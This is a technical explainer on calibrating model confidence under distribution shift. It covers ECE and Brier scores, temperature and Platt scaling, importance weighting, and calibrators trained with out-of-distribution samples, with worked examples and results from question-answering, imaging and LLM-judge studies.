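# Calibrating a model with out-of-distribution samples: how much depends on which samples are chosen

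## Confidence, calibration and out-of-distribution data

A machine-learning model that classifies images or answers questions usually attaches a probability to each answer. This probability, called the model's confidence, is its estimate of the chance that the answer is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples of decisions that depend on confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic system should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. Both decisions require confidence that matches how often the model is right.

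A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. Formally, P(answer right | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1. Modern neural networks are often far from calibrated, mostly because they are overconfident, so developers correct the confidence after training, using held-out data that resemble the training data. The correction often fails on data from other sources. Several research groups have therefore added a small set of samples from another source to the data used to fit the correction, which means the developer must decide which samples to add.

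Calibration always refers to some population of inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) points out that an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, can be calibrated on one kind of task and badly miscalibrated on the next without itself changing.

### Measuring miscalibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

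ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a question-answering model gives ten answers, eight with confidence 0.9 and two with confidence 0.4. Six of the eight high-confidence answers are right, and so is one of the two low-confidence answers. With one bin for confidence up to 0.5 and another for confidence above 0.5, the sum is as follows.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
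|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Up to 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.14, which many papers would write as 14%. The weights keep a nearly empty bin from dominating the result, which is why *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, prefers ECE to a plain sum of the gaps. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show that this model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one.

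ECE has known weaknesses. Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, and the result changes with the number and placement of bins, especially on small test sets. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins. Afrin and Shihab had only 24 test answers per task, so they used four bins and interpret the figures only in aggregate. Pavlovic (2025) reviews the objections in *Understanding Model Calibration* and notes that ECE is still widely used, perhaps because it is so easy to understand.

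The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The ten answers above give (6 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.22, and the two confident mistakes account for most of the total.

The two measures can disagree. A second model might give the same ten answers but put 0.7 on every one. Seven are right, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence carries no information about which seven. A third model that puts 0.75 on the group of eight and 0.5 on the group of two also has an ECE of zero. The Brier score is 0.21 for the second model and 0.20 for the third, because it also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It therefore mixes calibration with the model's ability, and a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration.

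Image-classification papers often use a version of the Brier score that sums the squared differences over all classes, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) do in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* With two classes, this version gives exactly twice the score of the simpler formula, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

### Temperature scaling

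A calibrator is a function that a developer fits after training to turn a model's raw outputs into corrected confidence scores. The most common calibrator has a single adjustable number.

Most neural classifiers first produce one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to one:

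p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Temperature scaling divides all the logits z by one positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax, so the probabilities are p = softmax(z/T).

Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Confidence drops from 87% to 67%, but the prediction stays the same because dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, in general, the top probability falls as T rises, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction.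 With K classes, confidence approaches 1/K (here one third) as T grows without limit, and 1 as T approaches zero.

To choose T, the developer runs the model on inputs with known answers and picks the value that minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the right class). Fitting a single parameter carries little risk of overfitting. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a 110-layer network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear map with about ten thousand parameters to the same logits, raised ECE to 25.5%.

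The fitted temperature T depends entirely on the model's answers in the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro point out that, in the extreme case where the model gets every calibration example right, fitting drives T to zero and the model's confidence to 100%. This can happen by luck when the set is small, and calibration then makes an overconfident model even more overconfident.

Temperature scaling also works when the developer sees only probabilities, since the logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the logits. That matters for language models that state their confidence as one number. Afrin and Shihab apply the method to a stated probability s by way of its odds, s ÷ (1 − s): raise the odds to the power 1/T and convert back. A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9. At T = 2 these become 3, which is a confidence of 0.75. In the example of ten answers, that is exactly the accuracy of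 the upper bin. The lower bin moves from 0.4 to about 0.45, and ECE falls from 0.14 to 0.01. (The lower bin went up because raising T pulls a single stated probability towards one half from either side.)

### Shifted data and unrelated data

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from one distribution. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The term OOD covers two quite different situations.

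In shifted data, the task and its possible answers stay the same while the inputs look different. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, call this covariate shift. For example, Roschewitz and colleagues trained classifiers to grade breast density from mammograms taken on one type of scanner, then tested them on images from other scanners. The same four density grades applied to the new images, so each prediction could still be right or wrong.

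Unrelated OOD data, which papers call "semantic OOD" data, belong to none of the model's classes. Roschewitz and colleagues also had a collection of texture photographs. A mammogram classifier given one of these must still return one of its four density grades, and any grade it returns is wrong.

The right confidence on unrelated data is zero, although softmax cannot go that low. With four classes, for example, its top probability is always at least 0.25. On shifted data, confidence should match accuracy, which varies widely. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. It correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, 48% of those in TriviaQA and 18% of those in SearchQA, two datasets that pair questions with web snippets. A rule that treated everything unfamiliar as wrong would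 reject the 48% of TriviaQA answers that were correct.

### Three data sets and two kinds of label

Any method that calibrates with OOD samples involves three sets of data. The in-distribution calibration set contains held-out examples from the same source as the model's training data. The chosen OOD set contains the additional samples that the developer picks to fit the calibrator. The deployment data are the inputs the model receives in use, and the developer may not know their distribution. Researchers represent the deployment data with test data that they don't use for fitting.

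| | Question answering (Kamath and colleagues) | Mammography (Roschewitz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution calibration set | Held-out SQuAD questions | Held-out images from the original scanner type |
| Chosen OOD set | 2,000 questions from a second dataset | Texture photographs |
| Stand-in for deployment data | SQuAD questions mixed half and half with a third dataset | Images from other scanners |

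The question-answering study uses shifted data as its OOD samples for calibration, and the unfamiliar half of its test set is also shifted data. The mammography study calibrates with OOD data unrelated to the task but tests on shifted images, so its calibrator has to generalize from one kind of OOD data to the other.

Labelling data from another domain means establishing whether each of the model's answers was right. That takes a reference answer or a reliable test, and the check can be wrong. Kamath and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer. When they read 100 confident answers that this check had marked wrong, all from one pairing of datasets, they found that 62% were valid alternatives or slightly longer or shorter stretches of the right text. Afrin and Shihab used fixed rules instead of human graders, such as running unit tests on generated code or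 comparing the final number in a mathematics problem. For summaries they had to rely on word overlap, with a small language model deciding borderline cases, and they treat those labels as imperfect.

Unrelated OOD data doesn't need to be labelled by hand, since nobody has to inspect a texture photograph to know that "high breast density" is the wrong answer. Roschewitz and colleagues describe their texture images as unlabelled and assign each one a target that spreads probability evenly over all classes. So even when a paper calls an OOD set "unlabelled", researchers may still know exactly which predictions on it are wrong. This depends on the set sharing no classes with the task, which is a safe assumption for textures and mammograms but needs more careful checking when a classifier covers hundreds of everyday objects.

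### Answering selectively

Confidence is often used for selective prediction, in which the model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the earlier example answers eight of ten questions (80% coverage) and gets 75% of those right, compared with 70% if it answered every question. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy on the questions answered but lowers coverage.

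Selective prediction mainly needs confidence scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, while calibration measures how closely those scores match actual accuracy. A model that puts 0.3 on all its right answers and 0.2 on all its wrong ones is badly calibrated but ranks them perfectly. The model that put 0.7 on everything had an ECE of zero but could not rank its answers at all. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing calibrator leaves the ranking unchanged. In the example, temperature scaling moved the two confidence levels from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.45. A developer who wants 80% coverage would accept the same eight answers before and after, but one who had fixed the threshold at 0.8 would go from accepting eight answers to accepting none. Calibration matters when the threshold represents a specific probability, as in "answer only if the chance of error is below one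 in five".

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which inputs have the higher confidence, even though it keeps the order of the classes for each input, as Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Suppose one input has class probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another has 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The first has the higher confidence at T = 1, but at T = 2 its confidence is 0.47 and the second input's is 0.52. In experiments on image classifiers, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but barely changed selective accuracy. Averaging several independently trained networks, which does reorder the inputs, improved selective accuracy far more.

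Differences in calibration between familiar and unfamiliar inputs affect ranking when the two are mixed. At a confidence of 0.6, the question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on questions from other datasets. Its confidence may rank answers well within each group, but a single threshold for the mixture accepts too many unfamiliar questions and rejects familiar ones that the model would have answered correctly. A single temperature can't fix this, because a confidence of 0.6 would have to rise for the SQuAD questions and fall for the others.

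## Why in-distribution data alone cannot settle confidence elsewhere

To calibrate the question-answering model separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions, a developer needs to know how often it is right on each. Held-out SQuAD questions can establish this only for SQuAD. Even a large collection of questions from other sources can't establish it for those sources without reference answers. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary deployments that differ only in how often the model is right.

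### Two deployments that look the same

Suppose every input in deployment is identical, so the model always gives the same answer with the same score. In deployment A the answer is right with probability 1/4, and in deployment B with probability 3/4. (The right answer can vary for identical inputs when the input leaves something out. Two patients with the same scan may not both have the disease.)

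The developer has labelled in-distribution data and as many unlabelled deployment inputs as they like. These data are the same in A and B, so any calibration procedure must return the same confidence q in both. The calibration error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, because 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The safest choice, q = 1/2, has an error of 1/4 in both.

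The proof assumes nothing about how the procedure computes q, so a more flexible calibrator or more unlabelled data would not help. The proof rules out a guarantee, but a procedure can still do well in a particular deployment.

Ordinary kinds of shift can produce the same ambiguity as this example. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the whole in-distribution data distribution and the whole distribution of deployment inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment. The developer also needs an assumption that fixes how labels depend on inputs there.

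Two common assumptions about how data shifts illustrate this. Covariate shift, in the strict sense, is a special case of shifted data in which the mix of inputs changes but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Under label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class are distributed as before.

Suppose a classifier either flags a scan as diseased or clears it. At the hospital that supplied its training data, half the patients have the disease, and the classifier flags 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. It flags 60% of all scans, and 75% of its flags are right. At a second hospital it flags only 36% of scans. If this is covariate shift, the probability of disease given a flag is unchanged, so 75% of the flags are still right. If it is label shift, the disease must be rarer there. A rate of 10% fits, since 0.9 × 0.1 +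 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.36, and then only 25% of the flags are right. The flag rate is the same in both cases, and in the example of Garg and colleagues the full distribution of inputs is the same too.

### What overall accuracy can reveal

The gap between a model's in-distribution accuracy and its accuracy in deployment does not determine its calibration error in deployment, even if a developer labels some deployment data and both accuracy figures are exact. Afrin and Shihab show this with a model that gives half its answers a confidence of 1/4 and the other half 3/4. It is perfectly calibrated on in-distribution data, so its accuracy there is 1/2. In one deployment nothing changes, and its calibration error is 0. In another, answers with confidence 1/4 are right 3/4 of the time, and answers with confidence 3/4 are right 1/4 of the time. Accuracy is still 1/2, so the accuracy gap is zero in both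 deployments, but in the second every confidence is off by 1/2.

Accuracy does set a minimum for the error:

calibration error ≥ |accuracy − average confidence|

The right-hand side averages the signed gaps between accuracy and confidence instead of the absolute gaps, so errors in opposite directions cancel and the right-hand side never exceeds the left. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6 must have a calibration error of at least 0.3. In the reversed deployment above, average confidence and accuracy are both 1/2, so the bound is zero despite the calibration error.

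Even with labels from the right distribution, temperature scaling cannot move a stated confidence from above one half to below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that if all stated confidences are above one half and accuracy is below it, ECE must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy at every temperature. The small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B answered 22.4% of questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the bound is 0.276. Temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.283, while Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, reached 0.060.

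In practice, the accuracy gap is a weak warning sign. Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling for eight LLM judges on one type of task and applied it to another, 448 times in all. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the resulting change in Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the judges graded answers from a different model.

### When reweighting works

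Under covariate shift, in-distribution labels are enough in principle. The developer gives each labelled example a weight w(x), which is how common that input is in deployment divided by how common it is in the in-distribution data. Then

average loss in deployment = average of w(x) × loss over in-distribution data

This technique is called importance weighting. The equation holds for any calibrator and any loss, so with exact weights and enough data, minimising the weighted cross-entropy gives the same calibrator as fitting on labelled deployment data.

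In the hospital example, flagged scans fall from 60% to 36% of the total, so they get a weight of 0.6. Cleared scans rise from 40% to 64%, so they get a weight of 1.6. At the first hospital, 75% of flags and 87.5% of clearances were right. The weighted accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.6 × 0.875 = 0.83, which is correct under covariate shift. If the disease has become rarer instead, the weights are the same but the true accuracy is 0.72.

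Importance weighting requires P(Y|X) to stay the same. It also requires the in-distribution data to include every kind of input that occurs in deployment, because weighting can't create missing examples.

Afrin and Shihab tested the technique on artificial shifts built from real judge scores, so they knew the true weights. They also estimated the weights as a developer would have to, by training a classifier to tell in-distribution inputs from deployment inputs and converting its odds into a ratio.

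They designed one of these shifts so that weighting had to matter. Answers with scores below the median were right 75% of the time, and answers above it 25%. The in-distribution sample contained mostly high scores and the deployment sample mostly low ones. In their version of Platt scaling, confidence cannot fall as the score rises, so the method could not fit the whole pattern and had to fit one end better than the other. Without weights, it fit the high scores better, and these were rare in deployment. In a different test, they kept the distribution of scores the same and reversed the relation between score and correctness.

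| Shift | Brier score, no weights | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs change, designed so that weighting matters | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Inputs change mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Only the relation between score and correctness changes | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

Estimated weights worked as well as true ones in the designed case. They made no difference under the mild shift, where ordinary Platt scaling was already flexible enough. When only the relation between score and correctness changed, even the true weights could not help, because each input was equally common in both samples, which made every weight 1.

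Weighting also failed on the real transfers between tasks, such as from mathematics problems to summaries. The classifier separated the two sets of questions almost perfectly, so hardly any in-distribution question resembled a deployment question. After the usual capping of extreme weights, the weights were nearly equal, and the weighted fit was almost the same as the unweighted one. Afrin and Shihab attribute the failure to this lack of overlap, but they limit that claim to how they represented the questions, by the frequency of words and word pairs. Each transfer had 24 in-distribution and 16 deployment questions, and a classifier can easily separate so few texts by their vocabulary. There might be more overlap with a different representation.

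Correcting for label shift did worse. Afrin and Shihab applied a standard correction that assumes label shift and estimates the new share of right answers from unlabelled scores. It improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 on artificial label shift. On the real transfers, however, its average score was 0.023 worse than that of the judges' raw confidence, and it did harm in 49% of cases.

### Why the best temperature changes

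Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, trace part of the problem to the ratio of wrong to right answers in the calibration set, which they call its difficulty. High confidence reduces the cross-entropy loss on right answers and increases it sharply on wrong ones. Right answers therefore lower the fitted temperature and wrong answers raise it, so the temperature depends on how many there are of each.

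The effect can be calculated exactly for a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. If a fraction a of its answers is correct, the cross-entropy after calibration to a confidence q is −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = a. A temperature T changes the odds from 9 to 9^(1/T), which must equal a ÷ (1 − a), so the best temperature is T = log 9 ÷ log(a ÷ (1 − a)).

| Accuracy on the calibration set | Wrong answers per right answer | Best temperature |
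|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 2.59 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 5.42 |

If the developer fits T on data where the model is right 80% of the time, the model's confidence becomes 0.80. If its confidence stays at 0.80 on deployment data where it is right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.20.

Zou and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network classified about 79% of the calibration set correctly. They built easier and harder calibration sets by changing the proportion of wrongly classified images, then tested the resulting calibrators on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Calibration was good when the altered set was about as hard as the original and poor when it was much easier or harder, even though every image came from the same source. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) reports an extreme version of this test, in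 which a question-answering model's temperature was tuned on questions it answered with 90% accuracy and tested on questions it answered with 10% accuracy. The fitted temperature was low and did not transfer to the harder questions.

Differences between real tasks can be just as large. Shen found that the best temperature for the language model Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The model answered 87.9% of the science questions correctly and 69.2% of the TruthfulQA questions. Across the eleven models in the study, the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tasks, so the temperature had to correct for nearly all of the difference in accuracy. The temperatures are rough estimates because Shen chose each one to minimise ECE on only 200 questions.

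Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. If a model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy on a harder set, the temperature doesn't need to change. In the example where the relation between confidence and correctness was reversed, both deployments got half their answers wrong, but the calibration error was 0 in one and 1/2 in the other. Zou and colleagues call their account tentative and add in the published version that distribution shift is not the same as high difficulty.

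More flexible calibrators don't solve the problem either. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a network. A calibrator with a separate correction for each node, fitted only on source data, erred in the same direction as a single temperature. The source-fitted calibrators lacked information about the deployment graph. The paper's formula for the best temperature uses one property of the graph, measured in both the source data and deployment, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the temperatures that worked best.

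### Clean-data calibrators in recent experiments

Fitting on clean data can still improve confidence under shift. A model that is overconfident on clean data gets a temperature above 1, which lowers its confidence. Shift usually makes such a model more overconfident, so the correction is in the right direction but too small. Zou and colleagues found this pattern with ResNet-152 on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. ECE rose from 2.5% at the mildest corruption to 7.7% at the most severe with a temperature fitted on clean images, and from 6.1% to 15.5% without calibration.

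When Afrin and Shihab fitted a temperature for LLM judges on one task and used it on another, the Brier score also improved, by an average of 0.147, though it got worse in 13% of transfers. The judges' raw scores were very poor, so they had a lot of room to improve.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models (EVA, ConvNeXt and BEiT) with three older designs. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied, so calibration raised their confidence. Corrupting the photographs lowered accuracy more than confidence. In the uncalibrated models, the initial underconfidence offset part of this change, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the corruption increased. The calibrated models no longer had that underconfidence to offset the larger drop in accuracy.

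For EVA, all four calibration methods in the 2025 study gave a higher ECE than no calibration at the two most severe levels of corruption. Temperature scaling added 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5. Calibration helped ConvNeXt on clean photographs, where its ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016, and on a newly collected version of ImageNet. But it raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Two of the older models, ResNet and ViT, still improved on both the new ImageNet and ImageNet-A. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) had already shown an example in which calibrating on source data left a model worse calibrated on target data than no correction at all.

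A temperature fitted on clean data can also have almost no effect on calibration when the images are degraded. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Each had a simple classifier on top to label satellite and aerial images. The researchers fitted each temperature on 400 clean images and then added artificial clouds. At the third of five severity levels, the clouds had reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling changed ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

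On clean images, ECE was below 0.04 for both groups even without calibration. A temperature fitted on those images had little to correct, and the data contained no sign of the overconfidence that clouds would cause. Because the clouds were synthetic, the figures are better evidence of the method's weakness than of the size of the error under real clouds.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks to detect two conditions in chest X-rays from one hospital system. They fitted the temperatures on 202 images from that system and tested the networks on images from another.

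| Network and condition | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, fluid around the lung | 0.75 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid around the lung | 0.76 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

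Zhang and colleagues stress that confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases. This was inevitable, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence in every yes-or-no prediction, right or wrong. The stronger evidence against the clean-data temperatures is that they did not clearly improve ECE, since the changes were small and their uncertainty ranges overlapped.

### What a chosen OOD set adds

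The proof about the two identical-looking deployments still holds when the developer adds a chosen OOD set. The developer would have the same extra samples, with the same labels, in both A and B, so any procedure would still return one value of q and be off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

The added samples can help only if the model's confidence relates to its accuracy in deployment roughly as it does in the combined calibration data. Choosing a particular OOD set amounts to assuming that it does. Afrin and Shihab conclude that reliable transfer requires "target evidence or a defended transport assumption", meaning either labels from deployment or a justified claim about what stays the same between calibration and deployment.

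The model that puts 0.9 on every answer is right 80% of the time on in-distribution data and, say, 40% of the time on the chosen OOD set. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to 0.80 when fitted on in-distribution data alone and to 0.60 when fitted on an equal mix of the two sets. If the model is right 50% of the time in deployment, adding the OOD samples cuts the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.10. If it is right 75% of the time, adding them raises the error from 0.05 to 0.15. The OOD samples help when deployment accuracy is below 70% and hurt when it is above, and the developer cannot tell from the two calibration sets which case applies.

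## Training a calibrator on labelled examples from another domain

The developer in that example has labelled OOD samples but cannot tell whether they resemble the deployment data. Kamath and colleagues measured how useful such samples are for question answering. Their 2020 paper was, as far as they knew, the first in language processing to study selective prediction on data from a new domain. They graded the model's answers on its own dataset and on another one, then trained a small second model on the mixture to predict which answers are right.

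### The question-answering experiment

The question-answering model is a version of the language model BERT that picks its answer from a given passage. It is trained on SQuAD, which is the source distribution. The chosen OOD set comes from a "known OOD" distribution, and the unfamiliar half of the test data comes from an "unknown OOD" distribution that the developer does not see beforehand.

Five datasets served as known and unknown OOD data: TriviaQA, SearchQA, NewsQA (questions about news articles), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and Natural Questions (queries that people typed into a search engine). Pairing each dataset as the known one with each of the other four as the unknown one gives 20 ordered pairs. Each test contained 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unknown dataset.

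The calibrator is a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It has seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the model's answer, and the five highest probabilities the model gives to candidate answers. It estimates the chance that the answer is right, and this estimate becomes the new confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 known OOD questions, and used another 400 of each to choose its settings. They trained a second calibrator on 3,200 SQuAD questions, with 800 more for its settings, so both had the same amount of data.

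This random forest can use information that temperature scaling ignores. Suppose the model gives its candidate answers the same probabilities, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, on two questions, but one question has a much longer passage. Temperature scaling must give the top answer to each question the same confidence, because it uses only the probabilities. The forest can learn that the error rate varies with passage length, so it can raise confidence for typical SQuAD questions while lowering it for others.

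### How much the other domain contributed

The table gives coverage when the threshold keeps accuracy at 80% or 90%. The figures are averages over the 20 pairs.

| Source of the confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Raw probability, after also training the question-answering model on the known OOD data | 51.8% | 22.8% |
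| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known OOD | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Using the calibrator trained with OOD data instead of raw probability let the model answer 7.8 percentage points more of the questions at 80% accuracy. Training a calibrator at all accounted for about 5.4 of those points, and replacing half of its SQuAD examples with OOD ones added 2.4. At 90% accuracy, the two contributions were 5.6 and 2.7 points. So roughly two thirds of the improvement required no data from another domain.

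The model answers only about 60% of the mixture correctly. Even a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one, can therefore reach at most about 75% coverage at 80% accuracy (0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75).

Test-time dropout did slightly better than the OOD-trained calibrator without using any OOD data. It runs the model many times, switching off a random part of the network each time, and averages the probabilities. With 30 runs per question, it reached 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy but took 30 times the computation. When Kamath and colleagues gave the calibrator dropout features, coverage was 58.4% with SQuAD data alone and 60.0% with OOD data added, a gain of 1.6 points. At 90% accuracy, the gain was only 0.7 points. Better features evidently provide some of what the OOD samples add.

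The OOD-trained calibrator increased coverage mostly on familiar (SQuAD) questions. At 80% accuracy, SQuAD questions made up 62% of those answered using raw probability and 68% of those answered using the calibrator. Given the coverage figures, this implies that the model answered about 76% of all SQuAD questions with the calibrator, up from 59%, while the share of unfamiliar questions answered stayed at about 36% or 37%. The calibrator recovered many correct SQuAD answers that a single threshold on raw probability had rejected.

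### Which dataset to choose

The calibrator beat raw probability for all 20 pairs, and by a larger margin when the known and unknown datasets were alike. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other most. NewsQA, the only other dataset with passages from outside Wikipedia, also helped with both. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's focus on combining facts.

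These pairwise results compare calibrators trained with OOD data against raw probability, so they do not show that OOD data helped in every pair. Suppose that for some pair raw probability gives 50% coverage, a SQuAD-only calibrator 56% and a calibrator with OOD data 54%. The calibrator with OOD data beats raw probability, but adding the OOD data lowered coverage by 2 points. Several pairs could be like this even with an average benefit of 2.4 points. Finding out would require comparing the two calibrators on each pair.

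An analysis of errors suggests why dissimilar data help less. With NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one, Kamath and colleagues read 100 cases in which the system abstained although its answer was right. In 45% of them, the reader had to connect a word in the passage with something mentioned much earlier, sometimes in the article's title. SQuAD and NewsQA passages don't have titles or such distant connections, so the calibrator had no examples showing that the model could handle them.

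Removing passage length from the calibrator's inputs cut coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, a larger change than the 2.4-point gain from OOD data. Longer passages contain more candidate answers, which makes errors more likely in any dataset. But length also differs greatly between datasets, so the calibrator can use it to infer which dataset a question came from. This is risky when the datasets differ in other ways. A calibrator that has learned from long NewsQA articles to assign low confidence to answers from long passages may assign too much confidence to answers on HotpotQA, whose passages are short.

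Recognising the domain is not enough to calibrate a model. Kamath and colleagues trained a detector on the same features to tell SQuAD questions from out-of-distribution ones and used its output as the confidence score. Coverage fell to 37.9%, well below the coverage with raw probability, because the detector could not pick out the unfamiliar questions that the model would answer correctly.

Training the calibrator on the known OOD questions worked better than adding them to the question-answering model's training data and relying on that model's raw probability. This held at every size of known OOD set tested, but the comparison does not establish how many OOD examples a calibrator needs to outperform one trained on SQuAD alone.

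**Proportion of unfamiliar questions.** The calibrator's advantage over raw probability was largest when the test mixed the two sources and nearly disappeared when all the questions came from SQuAD or all from the unknown dataset. With only one source, the calibrator has no difference in overconfidence between familiar and unfamiliar questions to correct. Kamath and colleagues changed the proportions in the calibration and test data together, so these results assume the developer knows roughly what proportion of questions will be unfamiliar.

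To see how much perfectly matched samples would help, they also trained the calibrator on samples from the test domain. They measured performance as the area under the curve of error rate on answered questions against coverage, so lower is better.

| Data from outside SQuAD | Calibrator | Question-answering model retrained, raw probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.5 (no retraining) |
| A different OOD dataset | 18.5 | 19.6 |
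| The test domain itself | 17.9 | 16.4 |

On average, a mismatched dataset gave the calibrator a little over half the benefit of a matched one (0.8 of 1.4 points). But with matched data, retraining the question-answering model was the better choice, because it also improved the answers. Training on 2,000 SearchQA questions raised the model's accuracy on SearchQA from 18% to 60%. Retraining on a different dataset rarely had such an effect. For example, none of the other four datasets raised accuracy on HotpotQA.

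### An extra class for mistakes

Shao, Yang and Ren (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, developed a calibrator for image classifiers that also learns from labelled OOD data. For a classifier with K classes, a small neural network takes the K logits and produces K + 1 probabilities. The extra class means that the classifier's prediction is wrong. In the calibrator's training data, correctly classified images keep their class label, and misclassified images get the extra class.

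The new confidence combines p, the probability of the predicted class, with m, the probability of a mistake. One version is √(p × (1 − m)) and another is 1 − √((1 − p) × m). With p = 0.5 and m = 0.4, both give about 0.55. The developer picks whichever works better on a validation set.

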